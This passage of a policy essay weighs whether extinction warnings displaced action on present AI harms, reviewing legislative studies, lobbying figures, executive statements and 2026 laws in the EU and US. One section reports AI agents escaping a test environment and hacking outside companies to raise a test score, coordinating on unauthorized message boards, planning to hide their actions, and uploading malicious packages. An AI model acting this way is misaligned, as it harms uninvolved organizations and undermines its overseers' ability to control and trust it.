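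More importantly, the survey's reported questions about AI's effects didn't cover extinction or loss of control, so the survey can't show whether the warnings had reached these officials, let alone changed their priorities. Like the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the officials rated each effect separately. Many had little reason to act on their ratings, since 57% thought their government was unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

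The speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied cover a longer period and are a closer measure of how much time officials spent on a topic. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Among those speeches, the share connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The share of all speeches that discussed AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

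This is good evidence that the warnings didn't stop parliamentarians from discussing AI and work. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings led them to discuss it less than they otherwise would have, because the speeches begin only a few months before the warnings, too short a period to establish the earlier trend. Many of the speeches also welcomed AI as a source of growth and better jobs, so more talk about AI and work doesn't necessarily mean more concern about workers.

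### Which messages legislators respond to

Some critics feared that extinction, because it makes a vivid story, would interest officials more than a report on hiring software. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, tested how stories affect legislators. Working with a think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random.

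Some of the messages were stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

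Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those in the control group, and expert information was about as effective. Messages about AI's social and ethical effects attracted as much interest as messages about economics and geopolitics, among both Democrats and Republicans. Present harms can evidently hold legislators' attention when they are presented through a good story.

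None of the emails was about extinction, and the experiment took place more than a year before the warnings of 2023. Clicking on a link also takes far less time than drafting a bill. To test whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, researchers could send half the legislators a story about extinction, send all of them a story about biased software a week later, and compare how many in each group responded to the second story.

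Such a test might give different results in different states. Schiff and Schiff found much more engagement in legislatures with many full-time staff than in those with few resources, some of which meet for only a month a year. A well-staffed legislature can assign frontier models and discrimination to different people, but where there are hardly any staff, one person may have to choose between them.

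### Who gets the meetings

The critics of 2023 also complained about whom officials consulted, and the figures support their claim of an imbalance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that reports the count, adds that Google alone had ten meetings, almost as many as all of civil society.

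Talk of catastrophe may have helped companies get some of those meetings, but they had other advantages. They can afford permanent staff in Brussels, while a small digital rights group may have one person to follow every technology law. The European Union was also negotiating the final text of the AI Act in 2023, which gave companies a strong reason to ask for meetings regardless of the talk of extinction. Several had already been lobbying on the Act before the warnings.

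New Jersey's task force consulted mostly industry, though its report called for public engagement and inclusivity. Migineishvili and colleagues counted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. The report never mentioned rogue AI, so in this case fear of extinction does not appear to have contributed to industry's dominance of the consultation.

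Industry also dominated earlier debates about other technologies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites legal scholar Ari Waldman's study of US Senate privacy hearings. At more than 15 Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, technology executives argued every time that privacy means letting people control what they disclose. Waldman thought this definition let companies claim to care about privacy while doing little to protect it.

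Corporate money and staff therefore seem enough to explain most of the imbalance. Counts of the Commission's meetings in 2021 and 2022 would help test this. If warnings about extinction gave companies better access, industry's share of meetings should have risen sharply after the spring of 2023, especially for developers of frontier models. If money and staff were the main cause, the share should have been about as high before then, and companies that never mentioned extinction should also have had many meetings.

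### Extinction in national politics

The warnings did get AI executives at least one important meeting. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and discussed how severe existential risk was. They argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, an idea that a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit the next month, so the meeting probably influenced his agenda.

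*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a text by four US senators, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The senators wanted an analysis of how likely AGI was and how great its risks would be, followed by a suitable policy.

Even so, most members of Congress had not publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by 2026. The essay that reports the Commission's meetings counts 40 current members who had, about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. Its author, who runs a think tank that urges officials to take catastrophic risk seriously, complains that most decision-makers are "busy regulating bias and deepfakes". This again reverses the distraction claim, suggesting that present harms distract from existential risk,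 but low interest in extinction doesn't show that work on bias caused it.

Leach studied six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Their titles covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, the future of journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. Two of the titles were about present harms and none was about extinction, but witnesses at a hearing on "rules" could talk about nearly anything. Twenty-one people testified over 15 hours, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants told stories about AI's past and future to support the regulation they preferred, and dismissed alternatives as infeasible or even anti-American. Appeals to progress and patriotism may therefore have had some of the effect that critics attribute to fear.

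None of these studies isolates the effect of extinction talk on national officials. Leach had no comparable hearings without the warnings, and the number of members who mention AGI doesn't show what they would have discussed otherwise. Chueri and Törnberg came closest to having the right material, but they analyzed only speeches about AI and work. Their search also found about 14,000 other speeches, many of them about AI, which they didn't sort into subjects such as extinction, surveillance and discrimination.

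A researcher could now sort those speeches and check whether politicians who began talking about extinction then talked less about present harms than similar colleagues who didn't. The researcher would have to allow for events such as a new model or a deepfake scandal, which can suddenly change the subject of a debate. They would also need officials' diaries, because private meetings like Sunak's would not appear in the speeches.

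## New warnings and new laws in 2026

Executives and professors issued most of the extinction warnings of 2023. In 2026 employees of the leading AI companies issued similar warnings, shortly after AI systems broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Critics again called such warnings a distraction, and they could cite a setback that summer, when the European Union postponed its main rules on present harms.

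### How the warnings returned

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary. They asked for less than the 2023 pause letter, which called for a six-month halt. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

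Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

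Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He didn't want to halt training now either, but he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators check them. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says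 AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

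The September warnings reached legislators within days. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that Coxon's posts had jolted some members of Congress before they returned to Washington. Gold's sources thought that only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting it. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

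Apart from the Bletchley summit, this is the clearest case of extinction warnings changing what officials paid attention to. But as with ChatGPT in 2023, the warnings came at about the same time as another possible cause, in this case the July break-ins. IAPP attributed Congress's interest to autonomous cyberattacks, and members might have taken up the subject even if Coxon had left quietly.

### What the critics said this time

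The critics made much the same arguments as in 2023 but emphasized war and corporate power more. An essay in the British magazine Prospect objected less to Hubinger's estimate than to journalists' reaction to it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Emily Bender complained that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they promise wonders or doom, while ignoring critics or labeling them skeptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thought that regulating for "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology that already exists.

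Bender's complaint is about a lack of scrutiny, and it would be fair even if nobody had been distracted. If a presenter had asked Hinton how he arrived at his number, it would have helped viewers whether or not they worry about extinction.

Others named the harms they thought the warnings were hiding. Salon (2026) interviewed the writer Cory Doctorow in June about a book that treats AI mostly as a labor issue. In September Salon quoted Timnit Gebru, who had told *Wired* that the "machine-god narrative" was meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to get rid of workers. She also said the industry contained many true believers. If she is right about both, the people planning the distraction are not the true believers, who would have no need to plan one.

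*The Nation*'s essay argued that fear of AI disobeying people keeps them from thinking about the harm it can do when it obeys. Its main example was Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Lavender did what its operators wanted, so better control over AI would not have saved anyone it listed.

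Before the summer, the AI Now Institute had tried to redirect the debate. Ahead of an international AI summit in India, it helped to publish a series of interviews, including *Frugal AI* with Gebru, that criticized a dominant story about AI and made a proposal centered on people's needs. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, took a position closer to that of people who warn of existential risk, since she also warned of catastrophe. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian news report, relays her view that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Her example was the use of AI models to help run nuclear systems, which she thought could cause catastrophic failures.

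The fullest academic version of the criticism, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), argues that talk of existential risk is an ideological distraction that sends attention and money to the wrong problems, helps dominant companies gain influence over their regulators, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The paper charts AI progress and research spending but has no figures on what regulators or funders devoted to either kind of risk, so its claims about these consequences are as untested as the critics' claims were in 2023.

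Polls also show little sign that public fear of extinction has grown much. The data scientist David Shor, cited in *The Nation*, found that 64% of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The Reuters/Ipsos figure from May 2023 was 61%. The two polls used different questions and sampled different groups, so the comparison is rough. Still, the difference would probably be larger if three years of warnings had transformed what the public worries about.

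### Marketing, capture or sincere fear

Suspicion of the companies' motives had spread across the political spectrum by 2026. In February, after an earlier resignation from Anthropic, Griffin argued in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that alarm is good marketing. Calo had made the same argument in 2023. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it.

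Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejected the marketing theory, although it called the risk of extinction impossible to quantify. Politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow data center construction just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company would be unlikely to advertise with a message that gives legislators a reason to stop it from growing. The article conceded that people who resign may profit from book deals or jobs with campaign groups, but this gives their former employers no reason to encourage them.

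That argument works well for Coxon and less well for Amodei, whose plan might cost Anthropic little if everyone had to follow it. He expected coordinated pacing to let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wanted government support for coordination that might otherwise be illegal, and the Associated Press explained that this could mean antitrust waivers. Companies would want such waivers whether they sincerely feared a race or hoped to form a cartel.

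In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- developers would have to assess their models' risks;
- models would undergo testing and audits;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law would regulate the pace of frontier development.

A speed limit would restrict Anthropic's main business, so the proposal is evidence against the view that AI companies talk about extinction because doing so doesn't hurt them. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting a bill after legislators added penalties. The list also gives critics some support, because all five principles are about how companies build and test frontier models, even though Amodei had named "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks in September. If Congress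 took its agenda from him, workers would have to look elsewhere for protection from that disruption.

### When AI agents entered other organizations' systems

Events that summer made it harder to distinguish speculative harms from present ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In late August, OpenAI and independent researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had been coordinating on unauthorized message boards and had planned how to cover up what they did.

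According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also got into a German wiki and RubyGems, which stores code used by programmers worldwide. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems intrusion said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

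These break-ins are present harms, since the AI systems targeted real organizations that had not agreed to take part in a test. They are also small examples of what people who fear extinction have warned about, because the agents pursued a goal by means their developer had not intended. In November 2025, El Louadi had sorted AI's dangers into an "observable" level, with bias and lost jobs, and a "speculative" level, with misaligned superintelligence, for which he recorded no observed impact. Nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence since then, but misaligned agents have broken into companies, so misalignment now falls into both levels, depending on how capable the system is.

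The Hugging Face break-in was minor compared with other present harms from AI. Amodei conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, while Griffin pointed out that chatbots have been linked to several suicides and murders. The break-in got so much attention because of what it might foreshadow. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

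Some skeptics of extinction risk still took the incidents seriously. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* saw little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but argued that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone conscious. An opinion article for ITWeb, a South African technology site, suggested investigating excessive permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision before concluding anything about superintelligence. It also objected that the phrase "gone rogue" turns a company's failure into a story about a machine. Bender and Gebru had made a similar point about language and responsibility in 2023.

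The two sides' remedies are more alike than their language suggests. The ITWeb article called for independent testing, incident reports and consequences for preventable failures. Amodei's list includes audits and evaluators who report incidents. They differ mainly over consequences and who sets the priorities. ITWeb's contributor wanted workers, affected communities and elected representatives to have a say.

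OpenAI ran the tests and gave the agents their computers, so it seems responsible for what they did. But the public learned what had happened mainly from the companies' disclosures, researchers and reporters. *The Nation* wrote in September that independent researchers had alleged other break-ins, involving more than two dozen sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

Two Californian laws show how rules made for one kind of danger can help with another, or fail to. SB 53, the state's frontier-safety law, requires large developers to report serious incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so a developer might argue that it had nothing to report, unless the incident met a separate test for models that deceive their developers. AB 316 contains no mention of extinction, but it may be more useful to a business whose servers OpenAI's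 agents attacked, because it stops a company from blaming its AI in court.

This matters for the distraction claim because some of the time Congress spends on runaway agents is spent on a present harm. But the victims in these cases were mostly technology companies. A hearing about Hugging Face doesn't help a job applicant rejected by biased software, and the applicant's senator still has limited time for both issues.

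### Politicians and employees who raise both concerns

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has pressed both concerns harder than almost anyone in Congress. In October 2025 he warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

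Sanders combines the two concerns by blaming the same companies for both. After Wang's warning in November, he cited Hinton on extinction and then called for an end to "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", a national moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. Fear of extinction gives him another reason to act against large technology companies, which he already wanted to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that corporate incentives cause both dangers, so they would probably have expected a politician to combine the concerns this way.

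The bill focuses more on future dangers, however. A pause on training new models would still let employers monitor and fire people with the software they already have, unless the new agency took up the matter. And some of Sanders's allies do rank the dangers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote after Wang's post that reining in frontier laboratories must be Congress's "top priority". Calo had singled out the word "priority" in the extinction statement three years earlier, and Ansari's use of it is equally good evidence that attention to one danger may draw attention away from another.

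Employees of AI companies also campaigned on present harms that year. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance and weapons are among the harms that Whittaker and Gebru accuse the industry of using talk of extinction to hide. Anthropic, which often warns of catastrophe, accepted a serious commercial penalty rather than allow these uses, and employees of its competitors took its side. The same workforce has not produced an open letter on that scale about biased hiring or the pay of data labelers.

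### Washington's voluntary promises

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a framework for the government to examine frontier models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that this restored a kind of oversight Trump had ended 17 months earlier by revoking Biden's order. Biden had required developers to report on their models, whereas Trump's reviews are voluntary. The order also covered cybersecurity and the defense of federal agencies' computers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it.

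The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four things each company agreed to do:

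1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. give a committee of independent board members the job of overseeing all this.

None of the four commitments mentions bias, workers or redress for people harmed by AI. A company could read them more broadly, since the signatories also agreed that their technology should behave "as intended". That could cover discrimination, which no company says it intends. But the listed examples would lead an auditor to look for weapons and hacking.

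The accord does badly for everyone on the five questions about duty, target, date, penalty and durability. The companies accepted four commitments, but the agreement isn't legally enforceable, and Trump could only call it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company may choose an evaluator it likes. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

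The critics' best American evidence of the year comes from a comparison with July 2023, when Biden announced voluntary commitments that covered bias and privacy as well as security. Three years later, the security commitments had grown to include auditors and board committees, and the promises on bias and privacy had disappeared.

Extinction warnings are a plausible cause of the growth, along with the hacking incidents, which the first commitment plainly responds to. But the warnings are a poor explanation for the disappearance of the promises on discrimination. Trump's administration had been removing work on bias from federal AI policy since January 2025, long before Coxon or Amodei said anything in 2025 or 2026, and it would hardly have asked companies for new promises on discrimination even without that summer's warnings. The promises of 2023 were also too vague for their loss to matter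 much.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. For years the press has used grand language about AI despite complaints that it exaggerates what these systems can do, and now the government's own documents will use it too. But Trump has called the idea of an AI apocalypse a hoax, so he evidently thinks people can use such language without fearing AI.

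### Europe postpones half of its law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates.

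The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. These frontier-safety rules therefore lasted better than the most important present-harm provision in the same law. Of all government actions in 2026, this looks most like what the distraction claim predicts.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and that some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also presented the change as a way to simplify digital law and help European companies compete. It did not argue that extinction was more urgent than biased hiring, and it made the proposal months before the new wave of warnings.

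Industry pressure is another possible explanation for the delay, though an imperfect one. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but they got it only for high-risk systems. One reason may be that the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models that same month, which gave developers a way to show compliance, while makers of high-risk systems such as hiring software had no finished standards to follow.

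Earlier warnings could still have contributed in one way, if fear of frontier models led officials to hurry the code along while the standards for high-risk systems fell behind. The missing standards would then be a result of displacement. But the Commission's AI Office organized the code, while European standards organizations, which rely heavily on industry experts, were responsible for the standards. Staffing records could show whether the AI Office neglected high-risk systems to finish the code, but the standards organizations' own slowness would probably explain most of the delay.

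People worried about extinction did not welcome Europe's decision to delay and slim down its AI rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them discuss policy, listed it among the disappointments of the period. The essay also complained about Britain, where an AI bill has stalled although 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers. Three years after hosting the 2023 Bletchley summit, Britain still had no general AI law to protect people from either present harms or existential risk.

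The European amendments also addressed present harms with a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators pressed for the ban after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, made large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people early that year. The ban is part of the Act's list of forbidden practices, which carry the highest fines.

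Within one law, Europe acted against sexual deepfakes in under a year and postponed rules on hiring software. A sexual deepfake has an obvious victim and hardly any respectable defenders, while the hiring rules impose paperwork on thousands of ordinary businesses. These differences have little to do with extinction. Rejected job applicants in Europe can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection, but they have to suspect the software first, and the postponed rules would have made its faults easier to find.

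### The American states

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will be the second state law on frontier models to come into force, after California's SB 53, which has bound large developers since January 2026. Large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company spending billions on computers, so the law will work mainly by making information public.

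In the 2025–26 session, California's legislators considered AB 1405, a bill on AI audits. As introduced, it would require people who audit AI systems to enroll with the state and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Audits could help address both present harms and existential risk, since an honest auditor is as useful for testing hiring software for bias as for testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

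SB 813, also as introduced, carried more risk for people with present complaints. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models as safe, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Supporters could argue that this protection would attract companies to a voluntary scheme, but it might also have made it harder for injured people to get compensation. If legislators ever accept such a trade in the name of preventing catastrophe, the text of the bill will be clear evidence of a frontier-safety measure reducing protection against a present harm.

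The legislature also returned to the idea of banning employers from firing people by software alone, the main protection in SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. The attention that frontier models received in the meantime did not stop legislators from taking up the idea again.

Colorado delayed its anti-discrimination law before Europe delayed its own rules. Both governments found it easier to promise protection against biased decisions than to impose the cost on businesses when the rules were due to take effect.

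Two federal protections became stronger in practice in 2026. By April, federal agencies had to apply the budget office's minimum practices to their high-impact AI, including software that helps decide who gets benefits. Since May, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required online platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize platforms that don't comply.

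### What binds, what waits and what is voluntary

| Status in December 2026 | Present harms | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Binding now | EU ban on AI-made intimate and child abuse images; US duty on platforms to remove intimate images; minimum practices for US agencies' high-impact AI; California's regulations against discriminatory employment software | EU duties for general-purpose models, with fines since August 2026; California's SB 53 |
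| Adopted, not yet in force | EU duties for high-risk systems, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028; California's regulations on automated decision-making, from January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Voluntary | No commitment in the September accord | Pre-release reviews under Trump's June order; the September accord |

The first row shows that warnings of extinction did not completely displace action on present harms, since people harmed by AI gained enforceable protections in the same year those warnings reached Congress and the White House. The number of entries in each box is a poor measure of protection, because the EU's postponed duties would probably have protected more people than all the binding present-harm provisions in the table combined, and the two voluntary frontier measures protect nobody if the companies ignore them. Governments mostly delayed or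 left gaps in the protections that matter most to the critics, which are those against biased and unexplained decisions about jobs, loans and benefits.

The table can't show why. Unfinished standards, Trump's opposition to work on bias and employers' resistance to new rules seem enough to explain it, but talk of existential risk could also have displaced some work on present harms. To find out, researchers would need to know what the Commission's staff, Congress's committees and Newsom's advisers would have worked on if no agents had escaped and nobody had resigned.
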